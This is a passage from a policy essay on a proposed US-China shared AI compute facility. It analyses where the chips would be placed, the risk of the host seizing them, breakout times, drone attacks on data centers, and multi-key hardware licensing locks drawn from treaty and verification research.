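Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is near and that whoever builds it first could disempower everyone else. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because its plan asks little of the United States, which would still decide most questions alone. That argument does not apply to a facility where China has a veto, because the United States would be giving up much more and most of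 the listed threats would have to come from its own allies, who might not make them for China's benefit.

Countries that stay out but stop training frontier models would also get cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Forethought's plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. China, with a sixth of the world's people, would get slightly less than 1 percent of the total equity. Countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. This gives small states a strong reason to comply, though for China the threat of exclusion probably matters more than the share of profits.

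Plan A offers China more. In the scenario, Chinese leaders already worry about lost jobs, social unrest and AI that escapes control, and they fear what the United States might do with superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would be an improvement for China because it is losing the race.

China may not expect to lose the AI race. The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and the reviewer doubts that anyone can be sure whether it will grow or shrink. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, some of which matter for building AI. Even if an eight-month lead would give the United States overwhelming power, Chinese leaders might not believe it. The reviewer finds it hard to imagine a rising and confident country accepting one of the most intrusive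 agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect.

A scenario co-author, replying for the AI Futures Project, conceded that this would seriously weaken the argument for China's interest in a deal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind usually does. The reply is sound but incomplete, because both governments must be willing to sign at the same time. If each government thinks it is ahead, neither wants to give anything up, and if they agree on who is ahead, the leader may prefer to wait. A shared fear of losing control of AI would give both a reason to sign regardless of who is ahead.

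The people who wrote the scenario do not expect an agreement of this kind. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of Plan A between 3 and 15 percent, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed between 25 and 50 percent.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their second meeting, in Washington in September, they agreed on the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about AI beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese statement uses the name "AI Dialogue".

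American officials quickly limited what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The White House's announcement also did not define what would count as an incident. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

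Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more open to cooperation. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all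 military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled. A fourth meeting may follow in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump objects to global rules, which a facility shared by two countries would not necessarily need. But it would require an American president to accept a Chinese veto over some American computing, a much larger concession than agreeing to a hotline.

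### Whether a small pilot could come first

A pilot facility would need much less computing power. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the mid-2025 price in MIRI's notes. At 30 percent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 39 days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. Each country could contribute half of the chips without giving up anything important, and would gain little by seizing them all.

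Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods suggests a first use for such a site. The two countries could test openly available models there, so neither would have to bring in its own secrets. Their engineers would learn whether they could agree on the equipment, the staff and the procedure for approving a workload, and how often one side blocked the other's requests when little was at stake.

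Belfield's partnership would instead begin with a pilot among allies. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. A pilot is compatible with both approaches and could give engineers time to fix faults before governments depended on the equipment.

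Until the United States and China began to move in chips they were already using, the joint facility could not show how they would behave once they depended on it, because both would still have everything they needed at home. If both had the same limit on home compute, the United States would have to move about five chips for every one that China moved, and Congress would probably question the difference.

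## Where the facility stands and whether the host could seize it

States that pool their chips have to decide where to put them. The host could later send in troops, expel the foreign staff and keep the machines. American officials worked through the same problem for nuclear plants in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The 1946 plan for nuclear plants

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy, and David Lilienthal led the board of consultants that advised it. The board's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments and companies would keep safer work, such as small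 research reactors.

The United States had all its main plants, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, on its own soil. Other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The board thought they would feel safer once the Authority ran similar plants inside their borders, so it wanted a "strategic balance" among nations written into the Authority's charter. Which countries got a plant would depend on strategy. The host government could then choose the site and take the electricity the plant produced as a by-product.

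The board did not expect anyone to defend a plant by force against its host country. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". The real protection was that other nations would have their own plants to fall back on. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and the state responsible would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where practical, in forms unsuitable for bombs.

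The plan had a weak point in its early years, because the existing plants would stay in the United States during the long time the Authority needed to build others elsewhere. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that they would still be ahead if the plan broke down during that period. The same fact gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the plan. The United Nations never adopted it.

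States could spread chips among themselves much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to spread reactors, and a seizure would be just as visible. The delay between seizing a facility and having a weapon would be harder to reproduce, because a reactor makes only the material for a bomb, whereas a data center can produce the finished model. A half-trained model on the facility's disks is the closest equivalent to a stockpile, and it becomes more valuable as training continues.

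### Four ways to place the chips

In the earlier example of a world with 100 units of AI compute, the joint facility has 81, the United States keeps 7.5 and China keeps 1.5. The table shows what each would hold if the agreement collapsed and every host kept the chips on its territory. It leaves out the 10 units that belonged to other countries from the start.

| Where the 81 units stand | United States | China | Other hosts |
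|---|---|---|---|
| One site in the United States | 88.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One site in a neutral state | 7.5 | 1.5 | 81 |
| Half in the United States, half in China | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| In proportion to contributions | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Half in the United States, half in allied states | 48 | 1.5 | 40.5 |

*A single site in the leading state* would be the easiest to build, because most of the chips are already there. It would also be the worst for the other side. Before the deal, the United States had five times as much compute as China. After a seizure it would have 59 times as much, so China would have been much safer if it had never joined.

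*A neutral site* keeps the chips out of both rivals' hands at first. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which would gain a huge amount of compute by seizing the facility but, as a small state, would struggle to keep it. The greater danger is that one of the two rivals would seize it first. That would mean attacking a third country, which might deter a government that would readily seize a site on its own territory. A neutral site is also easier to disable after a seizure, since neither rival would have to strike the other's homeland.

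*Sites spread among the members* come closest to the 1946 plan. If the United States and China each hosted half the chips, a breakdown would leave them almost equal, and neither would gain much by causing one. But the United States would have permanently given up its lead. If each country instead hosted chips in proportion to its contribution, a breakdown would restore the old balance. American negotiators would probably prefer this arrangement, and Chinese negotiators the equal split.

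Forethought's plan uses the distribution in the last row. It puts half the compute in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries and the supply would be easier to expand. If the eight other founders divided the rest equally, each would have about 5 of the 81 units, against 40.5 in the United States, and all eight would have to act together to match the American share. Only founders would host the data centers, so China would have no site even if it bought into the project.

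*A facility split into parts that need each other* would make each part less useful to anyone who seized it. Forethought applies this idea to the model's encrypted weights, which it would split among the nine founders so that unlocking them took two-thirds, or six. If the encryption worked, the United States could seize every data center on its territory and still not have the model. But it would have the chips and could use them to train another.

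Chips are hard to divide in this way because each one works without the others, but states could divide what the chips depend on. A site near a border could draw its electricity from the neighbouring country, and under Plan A American chips in Mongolia would need regular codes from China. Such dependence can weaken, because a host could eventually build a new power line, and seized chips would keep working long after the supplier stopped sending replacements. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar relationship between the United States and the Gulf states. The Gulf would help the United States expand its AI computing quickly, and the United States would supply the advanced technology. CSIS calls this "asymmetric interdependence", and the side that can wait longer has the advantage.

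### What the law can protect

Some governments already keep computers abroad in data embassies, which are data centers in one country that remain under the legal control of another. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, Estonia and Luxembourg agreed in 2017 to set up the first one, which would hold copies of Estonia's most important government data and run essential services.

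The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill in Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement with Estonia, contains the treaty's full text. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's permission, though they may presume it in a fire or other emergency. Nobody may search or confiscate the equipment, and the data have the same protection as state archives. Luxembourg must guard the premises as well as it guards its own.

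Lawyers from Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, warn that the usual treaties on embassies do not cover data centers, so a new agreement has to spell out each protection. It must also be enforceable in the host's courts before anything moves in. Even Estonia's careful treaty gives no immunity to people, so an engineer at a joint AI facility under similar terms would be subject to local law.

An agreement also needs exit terms. Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their data embassy agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Estonia gets its data and equipment back. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies would give guest countries 120 days to retrieve their data, according to EnterpriseAM. That may be enough time to copy a database, but it may not be enough to remove hundreds of thousands of chips. A treaty for a joint facility would have to specify which chips leave first and where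 they go. Otherwise, a host could lawfully end the agreement and keep most of the machines while the members argued.

Data embassies are spreading. Computer Weekly reports that Bahrain has had a law on them since 2018, that Monaco set one up in Luxembourg after Estonia did, and that the United Arab Emirates has signed agreements with France and Italy. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is offering to host other governments' data, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

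Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar, argues from the Estonian case that a state can exercise real sovereignty over its data abroad if it combines suitable treaties and technology, as Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) reports. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* is more sceptical and warns that arrangements presented as sovereignty may leave poorer countries dependent. The Estonian example is a weak guide to a facility shared by rivals, because Luxembourg is an ally with almost nothing to gain by seizing Estonia's population register, while the host of the world's largest AI facility would have a great deal to gain by seizing it.

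A state other than the host can also have a legal claim, because governments have authority over their own companies abroad as well as over what happens on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of them by number but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent among projects for AI. The figures are rough, because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

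A neutral site run by Amazon or Alibaba would therefore be only half neutral. Its members could avoid this problem by having a joint body run the machines, although they would still need American permission to use American chips. The Baker Botts lawyers note that sanctions and export controls can block the movement of data and technology even where a treaty protects the building. Richardson and colleagues point out that these legal claims give a government control only if it can enforce them. A host with soldiers at the site can usually enforce its own.

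### Power, water, visas and roads

A host can put pressure on a facility without sending anyone inside, by withholding electricity, water or visas. The Estonian treaty requires Luxembourg to provide working premises and to admit Estonia's representative, but it has no clause on any of these three. That omission hardly matters for a few racks of government servers, but only the host's own authorities can guarantee enough grid power for a site the size of Amazon's New Carlisle.

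In March 2026, authorities in the United Arab Emirates cut the power to a group of Amazon data centers after a fire, and Amazon expected to need at least a day to restore it, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. A host in a dispute with the other members could cut the power to a joint facility, using safety as a pretext.

The host could stop the facility by cutting its power. This would not give it a model, but it amounts to an extra veto that no treaty grants. More subtly, the host could delay visas for foreign engineers year after year until only its own people knew how to run the machines, which would make a later seizure much easier. Control of roads, ports and customs would also let it hold up replacement chips or inspectors' equipment.

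Members could reduce this pressure by building a power plant at the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes dedicated plants as a promising way around slow grid connections, but they still need turbines, fuel and water. The paper also predicts that foreign hosts would gain lasting influence over American decisions if much of America's AI computing moved abroad, because moving it back would cost so much. Spreading the sites across hosts would reduce each host's influence, since the other sites could keep running if one lost power.

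### How long a seized facility would need

Once a host has the chips, a simple formula gives the time it needs to finish a training run:

breakout time = remaining FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Breakout time is how long a state needs, after it starts to break the agreement, to obtain a decisive model. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose the run needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the host has seized 100,000 H100-equivalents, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each. At 40 percent utilisation, the time is

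10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about 289 days. With a million chips, it falls to about 29 days. Forty percent is slightly optimistic. At 30 percent, the times would be 386 and 39 days.

| Computing still to do | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 58 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
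| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

The top row shows why the timing of a seizure matters. If the facility had done four-fifths of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run, a host that captured the partly trained model would need only 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to finish it. Every member would know the schedule, so a host planning a seizure would wait until late in an important run. If it captured a finished model that it could use, it would need no training time.

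The right-hand column is close to the example with 81 pooled units. If the world has about 13 million H100-equivalents, as the earlier estimates imply, the pooled units amount to about 10.5 million of them. The 7.5 units that the United States kept at home would amount to nearly a million, enough to complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in about a month without seizing anything. Seizure matters more for larger runs. A 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP run would take about ten months on the American reserve alone, but less than a month on the reserve and the facility together.

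These times cover only the computing. The host would also have to replace the foreign engineers and get past any locks on the chips, and it might need to repeat research that its rivals had kept to themselves. Repeating all of the research would make the job about ten times as long, as it would for a hidden project. But the host would already have some of the knowledge it needed, because its own engineers would have worked on the joint project for years.

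### How fast the others could respond

The other members would know about a seizure within hours, because their staff would stop answering or come home. Their options would then depend on how many days they had to respond.

Courts would be too slow to stop a host that seized the facility. Under the Estonian treaty, the parties have three months to appoint arbitrators before either may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to step in. A host with a million chips could finish the 10<sup>27</sup> run in about a month. Sanctions take effect gradually, and a country that expects a decisive advantage by next month may not care about them. Building replacement data centers would take even longer.

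Force is faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists the steps a state could take against a rival's AI project, from spying and secret sabotage to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, missile strikes and finally a wider war. It does not estimate how long each step would take. In one case, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Iran was already fighting and had its weapons ready, so governments that first had to agree on whether to attack another member would need longer.

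A seizure of 100,000 chips would therefore leave the members time to negotiate, then apply pressure, then use force, much like the year the 1946 board counted on. With a million chips, they would have about a month and would need to choose early between a cyberattack, a strike and giving in. With ten million, they would have three days, and only something they had set up beforehand, such as a remote shutdown device, would be likely to work.

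The other members must be willing to act, as well as able to act quickly. Bombing a data center in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues think that cyberattacks would usually be enough, but a host could disconnect the facility from outside networks on the first day. A site designed to stay offline, as Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would already be hard to reach with a cyberattack. Attackers could still target the power plants and cooling systems around it.

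Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, leave their data centers unfortified, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. For a joint facility, this would mean deliberately leaving it exposed to attack. A host that cannot protect the chips from missiles has less reason to seize them. Burying the facility would make seizure more attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

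### Training spread over distant sites

The simplest way to spread one training run over several data centers is to keep a complete copy of the model at every site. Each site trains its copy on different data, and the sites regularly combine the resulting changes to the weights. Brookings notes that location matters less for training than for inference, because no user is waiting for an answer during training.

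Suppose a million chips are split equally among sites in ten countries, one site in each. A host that seized its own site would have 100,000 chips and need 289 days for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The other nine sites, with 900,000 chips, could do the same run in 32 days. If the host seized its site when the run was four-fifths complete, it would need 58 days to finish and the others about six, so the host would still almost certainly finish after them.

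With only two sites, each side would need 58 days for the full run, and neither would have a head start. Forethought's distribution gives the same result if the eight smaller hosts keep working together, but one of them alone, with 62,500 chips, would need 463 days. The protection therefore depends on the remaining members trusting one another just after one member has cheated. Even if the cheating member doesn't win, the others can stay ahead only by training the model that the agreement was supposed to delay.

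Alternatively, each site could hold only some of the model's layers, the stages through which a model processes its input, and pass its results to the next site. A host that seized one site late in the run would get a fragment of the model and, at worst, would have to start again. With 100,000 chips, that would take 289 days instead of 58, though reusing the fragment might save some time.

Splitting the model between countries slows training. A signal needs about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and training involves a vast number of such exchanges, so the chips might be idle for much of the time while they wait for data from abroad. Splitting the model protects the work already done, but a host that seized the chips on its territory could still use them for something else, such as a smaller model of its own.

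### Exposure to attack

An outsider might also attack the facility. The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 were the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Amazon runs its cloud service in the Emirates from three separate groups of data centers so that it can keep running if one fails, but two went offline together.

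Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The Guards later threatened the data center that OpenAI planned to use in Abu Dhabi, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states. AGSI also says that security at such sites is mainly meant to keep out intruders and offers little protection against drones.

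A $5,000 drone could disable a $20 billion facility, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). Members of a joint facility could add thicker walls, jamming equipment and air defences, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power lines outside. A promise from the host cannot guarantee a site's safety either. Data centers in the United States may also be vulnerable, according to Axios, and the Pentagon has few spare ones.

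*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) rejects the idea that the strikes ended the region's AI ambitions. Governments may well accept the risk of attack where power is cheap and the chips belong to a company. They would probably be more cautious about a single site that held most of the world's AI compute. Anyone who attacked a joint site would risk a response from both the United States and China, which might deter a state like Iran but not necessarily a terrorist group.

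Ten sites would give attackers more targets but make each one less valuable. If every site had a full copy of the model, losing one would remove a tenth of the chips and the run could continue. If each site had only some of the layers, one successful drone strike could stop the run everywhere until the members restored the missing layers from a backup. The members would have to decide who was allowed to keep backups.

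## How multi-key access would stop one state from running a workload

A host that seized a million H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a month if it could use the chips. Multi-key access would delay the run because the chips would need renewed permission from several states at regular intervals. A host acting alone would have to break or replace the locks before it could train anything.

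### From request to expiry

To run the same job with everyone's consent, engineers at the joint facility would submit a request describing the code, the training data, the number of chips, the total compute and the duration. The request would include a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The machines would check these fingerprints before starting the job, so the engineers could not get approval for one program and run another.

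A key-holder for each state then examines the request and, if satisfied, signs it digitally, which requires understanding the job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates approving individual workloads as moderately feasible within two to five years, but notes that the checker may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Sastry and colleagues suggest "zero-knowledge" proofs, which show that a claim about a run is true without revealing anything else, though they think the idea needs more research. Such proofs would probably work better for claims about the size of a run than for claims that the resulting model is safe, because nobody can yet state precisely what "safe" means here.

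Under a "k of n" rule, any *k* of the *n* key-holders must sign a job before it can run. Under a two-of-two rule, the United States and China must both agree. Under a three-of-five rule, a job can go ahead with two key-holders absent or opposed, but no two can start one by themselves. How the machines check the signatures also matters. A facility could keep one master key in a secure device that signs a job once enough states have approved it, but *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that anyone who gained control of the device could skip the approvals. It would be safer for the chips to check each state's signature themselves.

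The chips can start once there are enough signatures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock made of thousands of small circuits inside each chip. Each circuit keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit stops doing some simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip becomes useless. Each licence must match a random number that the circuit has just generated, so nobody can reuse a licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

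There would be too many of these licences for people to sign by hand. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand circuits that need two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, separates a slow process, in which people set a budget and a period, from a fast one, in which the hardware counts what has been used. The budget has to be in something hardware can measure, such as FLOP or running time. At a joint facility, each state could have its own signing computer, which would issue licences automatically as long as the job stayed within the limits that state's key-holder had approved.

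The key-holders might approve the whole plan at the start but release the compute allowance one week at a time. A week's work on a million chips is about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or a quarter of the run. Before each renewal, they could review the compute used so far and test results from the partly trained model. If too few of them sign, the chips stop when the week's allowance runs out. The licence also needs an end date, because an allowance counted only in operations would never run out on an idle chip.

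Short licence periods limit what a cheating host can do with permission it already has. A host that seized the chips just after a weekly renewal could complete a quarter of a month-long run, compared with about 3.5 percent under daily renewals. But with very short periods, a broken cable could halt the run. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair the connection or, if necessary, carry new licences to the site on a storage device.

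Members would also want to confirm that the chips had run the approved job. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes recording the data that passes between machines and repeating some of the work on trusted computers. Recording devices on a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data center costs, according to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Recording the much heavier traffic inside the data center would be harder.

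### Consent to start and the right to stop

A state whose consent is required can block a job by doing nothing, whereas a state with only the right to stop a job must notice a problem, act in time, and get its order through.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and so can block an order to stop. They conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew its licence. The kill switches in Forethought's plan would have to work this way or rely on equipment that the host could not disconnect.

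In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts, so a key-holder who could briefly cut the power could cancel every licence in the building. A host that moved the chips to a secret site would have to unplug them first, and they would need new licences when it switched them on again.

Governments are already considering a right to stop AI systems within their own borders. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down their most powerful models (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. Such a law would increase the US government's control over American companies without giving the Chinese government any control over them.

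If every state must sign each renewal, any of them can stop the work, and some may use that power to extract concessions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this problem for rules built into chips worldwide. In its basic design, all the approving states must sign new rules, which might last three months, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend existing rules. Otherwise, a state that had secretly bypassed the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

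Easy extensions could also let one state secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centers after all the states had agreed on stricter ones. The paper suggests keeping each state's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. It also suggests that states might accept a veto more readily if it covered only research chips, while chips serving the public kept running under a fixed set of basic permissions. A joint training facility could use the same division, since letting a training job's permission lapse would not shut down a hospital's software.

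### What the keys could lock

Keys could control several parts of a data center. The delays in the table are rough judgements that assume the host has skilled engineers and full access to the building. Nobody has tested a shared lock of this kind against a state.

| What the keys lock | What a lone host could still do | Likely delay | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the machines | Rewire around the locked switches | Hours to days | Ordinary switches and locks |
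| Network between chips | Run small jobs on separate machines, or install its own network | Days with spare equipment, months without | External limits are feasible soon; limits built into chips are only proposed |
| Job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips | Reinstall the software | Hours to days | Cloud companies control access this way, each for its own machines |
| Start-up software | Look for a flaw, or order a chipmaker under its authority to sign a replacement | Days with the chipmaker's help, otherwise weeks or months | Chips check the maker's signature, but not those of several states |
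| Circuits inside the chips | Alter the chips one by one, or bring in others | Months or longer | Designs only |
| Stored weights | Train a new model on the same chips | None for a new model; possibly permanent for the stored one | Encryption exists, but no rival states share the keys to a frontier model |

The start-up lock already exists, but in a form that favours the US. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that an H100 checks for signed software when it starts, using keys fixed in the chip at manufacture. If Nvidia's signature is enough to replace that software, the US government could order Nvidia to provide it, but China could not. A joint facility would need chips that also required the members' signatures before accepting any change to that software.

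A network lock works only if large training runs need fast links between chips. One proposal would limit traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than a gigabyte per second. But Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are far larger, so the lock would still slow a host down, but probably by less each year.

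Locks matter most at the largest facilities. With ten million chips, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes about three days, so a lock that held for a month would make the job eleven times as long. The same lock would add only a tenth to the 289 days the run takes with 100,000 chips. A host could also have different teams break different locks at the same time, so several locks together would hold for about as long as the strongest one.

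### Small jobs that add up

A state could try to divide a forbidden training run into permitted pieces. If key-holders reviewed only jobs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the state could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> run in 11 jobs just below that limit, each starting from the previous job's weights. The limit therefore has to apply to the total compute used to train a model across all jobs.

Petrie and colleagues propose placing a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip. It would attach a signed receipt to every result, recording how much computation had gone into it, and the next processor would add its own share. After the 11 jobs, the receipt would show the full 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the processors could stop the computation once the total passed a limit. The final receipt could show outsiders that the model had stayed below the limit without revealing the details.

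The members could also compare how much computing the whole facility could have done with how much the approved jobs used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. If a million chips could have done 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a month but the approved jobs come to only 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the members need to find out whether the chips were idle the rest of the time or running something else.

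Both accounts would miss some computing. A model partly trained at home would arrive without receipts, so the facility would have to reject it or retrain it from scratch. A state could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which would pass on some of the larger model's abilities with much less computing. Ansari lists this among the loopholes in limits on training runs, along with letting a finished model do more computing each time it answers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of computation smuggled in as training data. The facility could count the computing used to produce AI-written data toward a model's budget, but only if it knew where the data came from.

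### Coercion, absence and succession

A host could detain a foreign key-holder who lived near the facility and demand a signature. Members could reduce that danger by keeping their keys in their own countries and requiring several officials in different cities to use them together. Making licences expire also helps, because a forced signature would cover only one period and the key-holder's state could refuse to sign for the next. A stolen key is more dangerous, since the thief could keep issuing licences. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not unlock them all.

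A key-holder may also fail to answer. Ansari lists this among the unsolved problems of multi-key control, along with how to choose the key-holders. If silence counts as refusal, a government in a crisis could halt the facility by accident. If the other key-holders may proceed after a few days without an answer, a host could gain by cutting a rival's communications. One compromise would let the remaining key-holders continue an approved job for a short time but not start a new one.

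Governments change too, so a treaty would have to assign each key to an office and say what happens if two rival governments claim it. The design of the chips can make keys harder to manage. Petrie would have manufacturers build the code that recognises each key permanently into the chip so that no one could swap it. But existing chips would then not recognise a replacement if a state lost its key or had to cancel a stolen one. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in several places, which protects against loss but increases the risk of theft.

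The members could solve this problem with a software update that gives a state a new key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that take effect only if *k* of *n* parties approve them, and notes that an update could change how the chips accept later ones. But if *k* were less than *n*, the other members could also use an update to take away a state's key without its approval.

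### When the host holds the building

Whoever physically controls a data center can eventually replace its access controls. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe gateways that would encrypt everything leaving a data center with keys from both sides, so that neither could read a copy alone. But they warn that some of these protections weaken drastically once an attacker has physical access.

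Petrie designed the chip circuits mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and regards a state that openly unlocks chips it holds as a more ambitious test. A clear advantage of the design is that an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits in each chip without damaging the chip. Petrie and colleagues would add an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys if someone opens it and, optionally, destroys the chip. The enclosure would make seizing chips less rewarding, but a false alarm could be very expensive.

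Ansari argues that the standard should be hardware that reveals tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is not achievable. This makes sense against secret cheating. But if a state openly seizes the facility, the other members already know, and all that matters is how long the access controls can stop it from running a workload.

Multi-key access could also hurt the members who kept the agreement. If the facility is spread over ten countries and one seizes its site, the others can stay ahead of it only by using the remaining nine sites. But if every member must sign for a workload to run, the state that cheated could stop them by withholding its signature. The agreement would need an emergency rule that lets the others continue without that signature, and a way to prevent them from using the rule against a member they merely dislike.

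### What exists today

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and puts shared control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype exists. Off-switches built into chips are slightly more developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop technology to count and limit a chip's work, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

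A simpler lock could be ready sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes one, with the aim of having it ready within a year, ideally as a software update for chips already sold. The lock would switch chips on or off without distinguishing between jobs. A facility could use it for expiring licences, but key-holders would need another way to check what the chips were running.

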